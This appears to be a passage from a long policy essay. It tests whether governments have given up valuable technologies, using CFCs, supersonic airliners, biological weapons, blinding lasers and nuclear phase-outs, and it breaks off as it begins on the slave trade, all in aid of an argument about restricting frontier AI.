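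Officials disagreed about whether a restriction would bring the new chemicals to market. The Interior and Commerce departments and two White House offices told Reagan that a freeze would spur industry to develop them. The EPA doubted it. A company will sell a substitute only if a restriction makes CFCs scarce enough to cost at least as much. If a CFC costs $1.50 a kilogram and the substitute costs $6, scarcity has to add at least $4.50 to the CFC's price. The EPA expected recycling and conservation to keep the increase smaller than that under a freeze. It thought a cut of at least 50% would be needed to bring the substitutes to market, and the treaty set a 50% cut.

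Dugoua (2023), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tracked scientific articles and patents that mentioned the replacement molecules. Both rose after 1987, and Dugoua concludes that almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes came in response to the treaty and its later amendments. Dugoua presents this as evidence against the common view that the substitutes were ready beforehand, and against models in which governments sign only when an agreement costs them little. Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also gives much of the credit to the period after the signing, when panels of industry experts repeatedly found that users could cut their use of the chemicals faster than expected.

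Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the earlier period. They argue that the switch was feasible because producers already knew of promising chemicals, which could also earn them more than CFCs did. The two accounts can be reconciled, because patent counts measure effort, and firms put in most of their effort when turning a known molecule into a product. Before 1987 the industry knew roughly what it would sell, and in 1986 it conceded that it could do so within about five years if there was a market. It had no reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on plants until governments created that market. Government action therefore induced the substitutes, but governments had good reason to expect them.

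The treaty's later history fits this reading. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988, after new measurements of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. At each step governments committed themselves to a little more than industry could already do and then waited to see what it would develop, so they never had to vote to give up refrigeration.

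Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* helps explain why so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Its central argument is that a treaty has to change governments' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest, and that few treaties do this. Members of the Protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-members, so a country could gain little by staying out and continuing to produce them. The restrictions were also practical because production was concentrated. The European Community and the United States made over 70% of the world's CFCs in 1986, and the EPA knew of only seven American producers (Federal Register 1987).

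Poorer countries had more to lose from giving up CFCs because their people were just beginning to buy refrigerators. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty, and that developing countries bore the greatest costs of preventing this. China and India joined only in the early 1990s, after richer countries had set up a fund for the extra cost of switching. By paying most of that cost, richer countries in effect made CFCs marginal for China and India.

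### What replacing CFCs finally cost

No one has a complete figure for what the CFC limits cost. The best check on the forecasts is Hammitt (2000), *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, which compares them with the prices that CFCs reached under the limits. Estimates from 1986 were far too high for the two most common CFCs and slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113, and estimates published in August 1988 seem to have been too low. So the people who signed in 1987 did not simply pay less than they feared, though economists often cite CFCs as proof that industry exaggerates costs. The general record does lean towards overestimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that regulators had overestimated the cost of 12 out of 25 rules and underestimated 6.

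Much of the expense came from existing equipment. The EPA later put the cost of ridding the country of CFCs at $45 billion through 2075, and a DuPont employee writing in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout* still expected tens of billions of dollars in further costs after production had ended in rich countries. But by 2000, owners had converted or replaced 45% of the big air-conditioning units in American buildings, and the new ones saved them about $480 million a year in electricity, according to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*. Some of those owners would have bought more efficient machines anyway.

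Users needed less of the new chemicals from the same family than the chemical companies had expected. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone less. Andersen and colleagues calculate that by 2017 only about 15% of the old uses had switched to fluorinated replacements. For the rest, users had adopted other methods, prevented leaks or done without. Electronics companies, for example, began to clean circuit boards with water or changed the process so that boards didn't need cleaning.

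Compliance has been very good but not perfect. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, when the legal supply became expensive. Between about 2012 and 2018, monitoring stations detected new emissions of CFC-11, and scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery. Some people evidently still found CFC-11 cheaper than the alternatives a few years after 2010, when developing countries were supposed to have stopped making it.

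### Supersonic airliners

*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts that the ozone layer first became a political issue in the United States over supersonic airliners. Some scientists feared that exhaust from a large fleet would destroy ozone. Congress considered this objection among others, including noise and cost, before it stopped funding Boeing's aircraft in 1971.

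The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that airlines would buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990, even if the planes could fly at full speed only over the sea. At around $40 million each, that would have meant $20 billion in sales. Supporters warned that if the United States dropped out, airlines would buy the Anglo-French Concorde or the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 instead, and the country would lose its lead in aviation. The government had already spent close to $1 billion when the Senate rejected further funding by only 51 votes to 46.

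Sales of $20 billion over a dozen years would have been about 0.15% of American output a year. The forgone value was smaller, because airlines that couldn't buy a supersonic aircraft would buy other aircraft, and Boeing was already selling them the 747. Passengers missed out on saving three or four hours on an Atlantic crossing. By the standard for civilian goods, this was at most a borderline case of a central technology, although senators who believed the warnings about foreign competition may have thought the stakes were much higher.

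Congress's refusal to pay for two prototypes was also weaker than a ban, because Boeing could still build them with its own money. Neither Boeing nor any other American company did so, which suggests that they did not believe the forecast enough to risk their own money.

The 1973 rule was a real prohibition. It closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to supersonic airliners and shrank the market for such aircraft. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along its whole route, and people underneath hear a boom. In 1964 the government tested public reactions by making several booms a day over Oklahoma City for about six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the booms. The rule was probably not the only reason Concorde failed commercially. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January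 1973, a few months before the rule took effect, though they knew the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

Britain and France believed in supersonic travel and continued developing Concorde. Its development cost rose from an estimate of under £200 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion, and airlines put only 14 of the aircraft into service. Each carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying several times as many. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde from the 1980s, but taxpayers had paid for its development and the airline had paid very little for its aircraft. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people. Passenger numbers then fell, maintenance became more expensive, and British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003 for commercial reasons. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only about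 seven months, in 1977 and 1978.

The ban may be ending. In January 2025 Boom, an American start-up, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. At the right height and speed, the shock wave bends upwards in the warmer air below the aircraft and never reaches the surface. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the 1973 prohibition with limits on noise, and gave it about two years to set the permanent standards. NASA's X-59, whose long nose is meant to soften the boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025.

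These aircraft are a kind of induced substitute, because engineers had little reason to design a quiet supersonic jet until a rule made noise the obstacle. Developing them took half a century, compared with less than a decade for the main CFC replacements. Demand may explain much of the difference, since hundreds of millions of people needed refrigerators and few needed to reach New York in half the time. If Boom's airliner sells well, historians may come to think that the 1973 rule sacrificed more than people believed, but regulators in 1973 could not have known that.

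### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, after a months-long review by the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and outside scientists. Most of the advice was that these weapons added little to what the United States already had. They worked too slowly to be of much use on a battlefield, and their effects depended on the weather and were hard to predict. Nixon also had nuclear weapons for deterrence. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

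American trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could cause casualties over very large areas. This worried some of Nixon's advisers, because the weapons were far cheaper than nuclear ones and might give a poor country the power to threaten a rich one. The United States therefore stood to gain if everyone came to regard biological weapons as illegitimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, sided against them. For Nixon, biological weapons were redundant rather than ineffective, and they may even have had a negative value once he took into account who else might acquire them.

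The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but soon afterwards greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The full scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

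The contrast between the superpowers fits premise 1 if the United States gave up germ weapons because it saw little use for them and the Soviet Union kept them because it valued them. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, and if a nuclear arsenal made germ weapons redundant for Nixon, it should have made them redundant for Leonid Brezhnev. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before defecting in 1992, said that Soviet officials did not believe the American programme had ended, which would have given them a motive to continue whatever they thought of the weapons. The treaty also had no inspectors, so cheating was fairly safe. It is hard to say how much of the Soviet decision came from the value of the weapons and how much from distrust and the low risk of exposure.

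Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes in the 1980s, although Iraq had signed the treaty without ratifying it. The US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes today, which both deny. Scharre and Lamberth still class the ban among the most successful in arms control, because they judge success by degree and most states have complied. Many of those states had never wanted the weapon, so complying took no effort. The useful evidence comes from the few states that had a programme or could easily have built one, and their record of compliance is mixed.

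### Blinding lasers

Several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyes before governments met in Vienna in 1995 to ban them. Britain had put lasers on warships during the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle attacking pilots. The Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that it said could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to find and disable enemy optics. This laser could also have blinded soldiers looking through those optics.

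None of these weapons had become important to how any army fought. In September 1995 the Pentagon, which had earlier opposed a ban, announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the next month, about when governments including China's adopted the protocol in Vienna. Officers could do the same jobs by shooting the enemy soldier, destroying the optics with a shell or hiding behind smoke.

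The protocol left armies most of what they wanted. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, and governments may not transfer these lasers to anyone. Binoculars and gunsights don't count as ordinary glasses, so an army may still aim a laser at an enemy's sights. The protocol also doesn't prohibit incidental blindness, though governments must take precautions against it. Other military lasers stayed legal, including dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm the eye.

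A dazzler gives an army much of the benefit of a blinding laser, because a driver or gunner who can't see for ten seconds is out of action when it matters. American troops later used green dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq to stop drivers who ignored other warnings. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance, because the beam spreads as it travels. Light that only dazzles at 300 metres may burn the retina at 10. An army with a legal dazzler has little reason to evade the ban, even though this overlap could have made evasion easy.

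Scharre and Lamberth say that the ban has worked "remarkably well to date", and they credit simple rules like this one. More than 100 countries have joined, and no army is known to have used a banned laser in war since. As Crootof argued, these countries gave up little. The protocol's drafters also acted early, before any army had trained large numbers of soldiers with the weapon or built its tactics around it. The weapon's low value and the ban's early date are both good explanations for the ban's success, and we cannot separate their effects from one case.

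### How the four compare

| Good | Believed value before | Substitute available before | Substitute induced afterwards | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Usually under 0.1% of income a year, if cuts were gradual | Cheap for sprays, known but not ready for cooling | Yes, within about a decade | Very high, with smuggling and a lapse in China |
| Supersonic airliners | Disputed, about 0.15% of income a year in sales at most | Ordinary jets | Quiet supersonic designs, after 50 years | High for the American overland ban, but Britain and France built Concorde |
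| Biological weapons | Low for Nixon, apparently high for Soviet leaders | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None needed | Most states complied, the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Blinding lasers | Low, with few in service | Dazzlers, guns and smoke | Better dazzlers | No known use in war since the ban |

The sceptics are right about blinding lasers and the American decision on biological weapons. They are probably right about supersonic airliners too, though if a few senators had voted differently, the government would have pursued a technology it had overvalued. None of the three cases shows a government giving up something it believed was central to its economy or defence. The highest estimates made at the time, from DuPont and the FAA, don't change this, since neither comes near 1% of national income, even counting sales instead of forgone value.

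CFCs fit the sceptics' account less well. Giving them up would sacrifice little value only if the cuts were gradual and replacements arrived, and in 1987 nobody had a replacement ready for the world's refrigerators. An immediate ban might have cost far more than any figure in the forecasts. Governments made CFCs marginal partly by starting with the easy uses, announcing later cuts years ahead and helping poorer countries to pay. Governments could use the same method to restrict other technologies, but it relied on chemists who already had candidate replacements in mind. Announcing a gradual phase-out is a much bigger gamble when nobody has any idea what a replacement would look like.

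## Nuclear power: what giving it up cost

People who suspect that governments give up more than marginal goods often cite nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that some countries forgo billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and accept thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid using it. If so, nuclear power is a harder test than the four precedents, because it already supplied much of the electricity in several countries when the public turned against it.

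Germany closed working plants. Nuclear power supplied between a fifth and a quarter of its electricity in 2010, when Angela Merkel's government postponed an earlier phase-out. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, and about 250,000 Germans protested. Within three months the government decided to close all 17 reactors by 2022. Eight never reopened after that spring, and the last three shut in April 2023.

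Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum. Its reactors supplied less than 5% of its electricity in 1986, but it was planning many more. According to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017), the government's 1985 energy plan still called for 12,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. That capacity might have produced 80 terawatt-hours a year, about two-fifths of what Italians then used. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, between 70% and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions, such as whether the national government could overrule a town that refused a plant. None of the questions proposed closing a reactor, but Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to restart nuclear power, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

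The United States never banned reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The share was about 12% when utilities stopped ordering reactors and has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

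The cost of giving up nuclear power depends on whether a country closes old plants or declines to build new ones. AI Impacts cites estimates by the investment bank Lazard that electricity from an existing American reactor costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $129–198 from a new reactor, $65–159 from a new coal plant and $44–73 from a new gas plant. A government that closes a working reactor therefore gives up cheap electricity, while one that discourages new reactors may give up nothing, unless its own rules make them expensive. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that new reactors would cost Germany far more than wind and solar power. That could be true even if closing its old reactors was an expensive mistake.

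### The German closures

The most detailed study is Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, published in 2022 in the Journal of the European Economic Association. They had to work out what German power plants would have done if the reactors had kept running. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* that they trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and transmission limits. They then ran the model with and without the closed reactors and calculated the difference in costs and pollution.

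Coal plants and imports made up most of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. That is about 0.1–0.3% of German national income over the period, a loss that is neither clearly marginal nor clearly large.

AI Impacts and many others use higher figures from a working paper with the same title by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020). It had data only up to 2017 and put the cost at $12.2 billion a year, or about 0.33% of national income. Of this, $1.6 billion was the extra cost of running other plants and buying imports, $1.8 billion was climate damage, and $8.7 billion was the value of about 1,100 lives lost each year. The savings on nuclear waste and accident risk were only $0.2 billion.

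The total depends heavily on how the researchers valued a life. They used $7.9 million in the working paper, and using $3 million would have cut the total to $6.4 billion. When they instead estimated the deaths from readings at pollution monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion.

Fogel's measure of social savings, which counts only the extra cost of doing the same job by other means, gives a much smaller loss. The closures removed about 53 million megawatt-hours a year, and replacing each one cost about $30 more:

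$30 × 53 million ≈ $1.6 billion

This is about 0.04% of German national income, well within the range of a marginal good. The closures therefore cost the electricity system little, but they cost society much more.

Even the larger figures cover the closure of only about half of Germany's nuclear capacity. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that the working paper counted deaths only among residents of Germany, although the smoke drifted into neighbouring countries. On the other hand, Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this in the working paper, their estimate of the annual cost fell to $10.4 billion.

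The study also ends before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) estimates that another 10 gigawatts of working reactors in France, where many were out of service, would have lowered French wholesale prices by 11.2% that year, or about €31 per megawatt-hour. Across all French consumption, that comes to about €14 billion, or 0.5% of French national income, although much of it would have been a transfer from power companies to their customers. The value lost by giving up a reactor therefore depends on the price of gas, which no government could have known when it decided on a phase-out.

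### Japan after Fukushima

Japan was unusual in losing nearly all its nuclear power within about a year. Reactors had supplied over a quarter of its electricity in 2010. Operators had to shut each one for a regular inspection, and local and national authorities then wouldn't let it restart, though the government didn't ban reactors. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and closed again in 2013, and no reactor ran again until August 2015.

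Utilities imported more gas, oil and coal. Japan's economy ministry put the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion for the 2013 financial year, or 0.7% of national income. This is the largest direct cost in any of these cases, partly because imported gas was then very expensive.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that earlier researchers had attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima. Prices rose by up to 38%, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. The paper uses these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and then how many more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

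The 21 cities held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, about 4,600 people died over the four years. Valuing each life at $7.9 million, as in the German working paper, gives about $9 billion a year, or 0.2% of national income. This is a crude extrapolation, since homes and winters differ across Japan, and it leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. Adding the fuel bill brings the loss in the worst year to about 0.9% of national income.

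### The American and Italian estimates

AI Impacts' figure for the United States is a short calculation. It supposes that, under better regulation, nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, and that it replaced coal for 20% of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year:

$20 × 800 million = $16 billion

That is about 0.07% of American national income. If the reactors replaced gas plants instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, because gas has become so cheap in the United States.

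The $20 gap comes partly from comparing countries. AI Impacts starts from a cost of about $150 per megawatt-hour for new American reactors and assumes that construction accounts for 80% of it. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much. At South Korean construction costs, American nuclear power would cost

$150 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4) = $60

But this attributes the whole difference to regulation. South Korea also has experienced crews and has built similar reactors one after another, and better American rules wouldn't have produced either of these quickly.

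Counting pollution makes the American loss much larger. AI Impacts calculates that replacing the coal would prevent $30 billion of climate damage and 20,000 deaths a year. At $7.9 million a life, the total cost rises to about $200 billion, or nearly 0.9% of national income. The higher values that American agencies place on a life would push it past 1%, which would count as a large loss.

The death toll is too high for recent years but roughly right for earlier ones. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributes about 43,000 deaths a year to American coal plants between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed filters. At the earlier rate, replacing 800 million megawatt-hours of coal power would have saved about 17,000 lives a year. Around 2000, the United States may have been losing about 1% of national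 income by burning coal instead of using reactors it might have built.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives a still higher figure, estimating that the worldwide slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. The American figure works out to about 4 million years of life annually. Most estimates put all American deaths from fine-particle pollution below 200,000 a year, which would mean at most 2 million years of life lost annually if each victim loses about ten. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the global figure literally.

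The only figure for Italy comes from a politician. In 2008 the new pro-nuclear government called abandoning nuclear power a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion. Spread over the 21 years since the referendum, that is €2.4 billion a year, or about 0.15% of Italy's national income in 2008. The government was campaigning for new reactors, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity beforehand | Direct cost, share of national income | With deaths and, where estimated, climate damage |
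|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, about half of its capacity | 20–25% | 0.04% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Japan, 2013 | Over 25% | 0.7% | About 0.9%, without pollution |
| United States, if reactors had replaced coal | About 12% | 0.07% | About 1%, less in recent years |
| United States, if reactors had replaced gas | About 12% | Near zero | About 0.15% |
| Italy | Under 5% | About 0.15%, by a government's claim | No estimate |

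### Electricity was never given up

Barnett and colleagues set nuclear power aside because it had good substitutes, and they are right that no country gave up electricity. According to the German working paper, hard coal, gas and imports replaced nearly nine-tenths of the lost output, and wholesale prices rose by only 3.9%. Factories run equally well on electricity from coal plants and reactors, so electricity buyers hardly noticed the change. They would have had no such substitute under a ban on all electricity generation.

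But their claim that the substitutes were nearly as cheap is true only of the price buyers paid. Dividing the published estimate of €3–8 billion by 53 million megawatt-hours gives a loss of €56–150 per megawatt-hour. Even the low figure was more than the usual wholesale price of German electricity in those years. The replacement looked cheap mainly because its price left out the harm to people who breathed the smoke.

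The claim that actors give up a technology only when they lose little by it fits Germany if only the decision-makers' own losses count, because most of the loss fell on people who didn't know they were bearing it. The claim fits less well if the whole country's loss counts. Germany gave up something worth more than a typical marginal good, and what Japan and perhaps the United States gave up was close to large in value. None of the three lost anything like the quarter of national income that Mexico and Argentina might have lost without railways.

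### Who paid, and what they knew

The four German companies that owned the reactors opposed the phase-out. According to the working paper, operating profits from nuclear plants fell by $1.6 billion a year, or 35%. But the same companies owned many coal and gas plants, and profits rose by 17% at plants burning lignite (brown coal) and by 64% at those burning hard coal. The companies would also have had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel if they had kept the reactors, and the government later compensated them for part of their losses. A company that sells only AI models would have no second business to offset its losses.

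The sellers of a substitute may also campaign for a restriction. Makarin and colleagues studied donations from fossil fuel companies to members of the US Congress. After Chernobyl these donations increased, and members who received more of them became more likely than others to vote against nuclear power, which they had not been before. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These members did not speak more often about other safety issues, as they might have if they simply cared more about safety. Companies may have given more to politicians who already agreed with them, so the pattern doesn't prove that the money changed votes. But it does suggest that a good substitute helps a restriction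 in two ways, by reducing the loss and by creating an industry that gains.

German ministers knew some of the costs in 2011. They had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier, so they knew what the reactors were worth to their owners. They could expect higher prices and more carbon emissions. Jarvis and colleagues write that earlier studies had looked mainly at these effects nationwide and had missed the pollution around individual plants, which turned out to be the largest cost. The government suspended the extension almost immediately after the accident, so it had little time to calculate the costs.

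Voters knew even less, but they seem to have been willing to pay for energy policy. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. They were also paying for wind and solar power through a charge that made up about a quarter of a household's electricity price. That programme cost €26 billion in 2017, or 0.8% of national income. Much of the money went to German owners of wind turbines and solar panels, so it wasn't all a loss to the country. Still, voters continued to support an energy policy with a large and visible cost, which suggests they would accept more than trivial costs.

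Perhaps they thought the danger justified it. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by asking how likely a disaster would have to be. Closing the reactors about ten years early would cost roughly $250 billion between 2011 and 2032, on the working paper's figures, and the highest estimates for Fukushima were about $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if the chance of a disaster on that scale in Germany during those 21 years was

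$250 billion ÷ $750 billion ≈ 33%

With the lower costs in the published version, the figure is between 10% and 25%. One estimate they cite implies about a 50% chance of an accident worldwide over 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years would be at most 1%. To justify the closures on these grounds alone, a government would have had to weigh the harm from an accident at least ten times as heavily as its expected cost.

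In Italy, the ballot questions were about siting and subsidies, and did not include an estimate of what giving up nuclear power would cost. Japan closed its reactors one by one as they came up for inspection, and American regulators decided on individual rules. So nobody in these countries weighed a reliable estimate of the total loss against the danger and chose to accept the loss. Nuclear power shows that a country can keep up an expensive restriction for decades. It is weaker evidence about whether a government would adopt one after seeing the full cost. Restricting frontier AI might require a government to do that, if companies and rival states were advertising the technology's value every day.

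### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The American case counts as restraint only if somebody still wanted to build reactors. Koomey and Nate Hultman argue in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the economics of building reactors had become unfavorable before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Utilities made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

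Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979. Utilities had already postponed 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

One reason was that demand began to grow more slowly. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to about 3%, which adds only a third in the same time. Utilities that had ordered enough plants to meet a doubling in demand now had far too many on the way. They normally kept 15–20% more capacity than they needed at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above about 30% until at least 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Promise Fades* cited a brokerage's forecast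 that the country would have enough capacity at the end of the 1980s even if utilities cancelled another 18 nuclear plants.

Interest rates, which peaked at about 20% around 1980, did further damage, because a utility has to borrow for years before a reactor earns anything. Time reported that the average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve, partly because of safety and environmental concerns. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of construction grows to a debt of $1.95 after seven years and $3.14 after twelve. Regulation and interest rates therefore multiplied each other's effects, so the damage can't be divided between them.

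Koomey's dates are good evidence that Three Mile Island did not cause the collapse, but weaker evidence about regulation in general, because regulators had been tightening the rules since the late 1960s. Devanney, in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear*, agrees that the American industry was dead before the accident. But he argues that costs had made most reactors uneconomic by 1975, and elsewhere he blames regulation for those costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers some support for blaming regulation. It finds higher construction costs for nuclear plants, but not coal plants, in states with stronger environmental politics. If inflation and expensive labour were the whole explanation, coal plants in those states should have cost more too.

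Poor management also contributed. Companies began building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) argues that large reactors, each built to order, are inherently slow and prone to error. Government support hasn't solved these problems. According to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, subsidies that Congress passed in 2005 led to four new reactors. Builders abandoned two of them and finished the others in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

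Many of the cancelled reactors would therefore not have been built under any rules, at least during the surplus of the 1980s. Regulation probably mattered more later, when utilities needed new plants again and chose coal and gas. This makes the United States a weaker example of restraint than Germany, where the reactors ran profitably until the government closed them.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

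Several governments have begun to undo these restrictions.

| Country | Restriction | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law to close reactors and ban new ones | Parliament repealed it in May 2025, but three reactors closed that year |
| Italy | No nuclear power since 1990 | The cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to allow new reactors |
| Switzerland | Voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017 | The government asked Parliament in August 2025 to lift it |
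| Taiwan | Last reactor closed in May 2025 | About 74% of voters backed a restart that August, but too few voted for the result to count |
| Japan | Most reactors idle since 2011 | A 2025 plan dropped the goal of relying less on them, and Fukushima's owner restarted its first reactor in January 2026 |
| Germany | Last reactors closed in 2023 | Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious mistake, but dismantling continues |
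| United States | No ban, but high costs | Owners are working to reopen closed plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa |

Energy security was the main reason in Europe and East Asia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how dangerous it was to rely on imported gas, and Japan and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel. *Power play* (2026), a study of German and Italian electricity prices, says that Germany's last closures "may have been counterproductive" because they removed a low-carbon alternative while the country still needed to use less fossil fuel. It cites an estimate by Glynos and Scharf that keeping three reactors open for the first months of 2023 reduced gas use and wholesale prices.

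In the United States the new demand comes largely from data centres. Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, says this is why some of the largest technology companies have embraced nuclear power. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, and Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the plant in Iowa. A company that needs reliable power around the clock will pay extra for it, so these contracts let the owner capture more of the plant's value.

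The timing fits the idea that restraint fades when a good becomes more valuable. But the Fukushima accident was also further in the past, and climate change had given many environmentalists a reason to reconsider nuclear power. Because fear of nuclear power fell as its value rose, the reversals can't show how much each change contributed.

Germany is an exception. Its government closed the last three reactors in April 2023, soon after the worst energy crisis in decades. They supplied about 6% of the country's electricity, and 59% of Germans opposed the closure in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month. By then the Greens, who had fought nuclear power since the party's founding, were in the governing coalition, and the operators had spent years preparing to close. Italy is another exception. It depended heavily on imported energy, but in 2011 it voted overwhelmingly against reactors, a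 few months after Fukushima. Both cases suggest that a rise in a technology's value may weaken a restriction without ending it.

The reversals have also changed laws more than they have increased electricity generation. Belgium repealed its phase-out in the same year that it permanently closed three reactors. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton observe in *New Nuclear Responsibility* that delays and cost overruns have repeatedly ended earlier American hopes of a revival. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that the current revival could provoke new opposition if local communities bear the risks and gain little. A country that stops building reactors loses its trained crews and suppliers, so the effects of a restriction can outlast it by decades.

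A restriction on frontier AI might be easier to reverse than the closure of a nuclear plant. If a government allowed large training runs again, the data centres, published research and old models would still exist, and a company could start using them within weeks. AI Impacts expects that a long pause would also slow the search for better training methods, as money and talented people moved to other industries. But chips are much easier to switch back on than a dismantled reactor, and the companies that owned them would have reason to lobby for an end to the ban from its first day.

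## The slave trade and fossil fuels: restricting what an economy relied on

Countries that closed their reactors still had electricity, so nuclear power can't show whether a government would give up something its economy relied on. The slave trade and fossil fuels come closer to testing this. In 1807 Britain, then the leading slave-trading nation, banned its own Atlantic slave trade and spent the next sixty years trying to end other countries' trade. Since the 1990s most governments have promised to burn less coal, oil and gas, which supply most of the world's energy.

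The slave trade, which did terrible harm to millions of people, was a practice and not a technology. It is relevant because premise 1 of the sceptics' argument is about what people in power will give up, and many powerful people in Britain profited from the trade.

### Was the trade still valuable in 1807?

Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, worth about 4% of Britain's national income. Including shipping, industries that used the plantations' crops, and exports to the plantations brings the total to about 11% of British output. In most of the sugar colonies, more enslaved people died than were born, so planters needed the slave trade to maintain their workforce.

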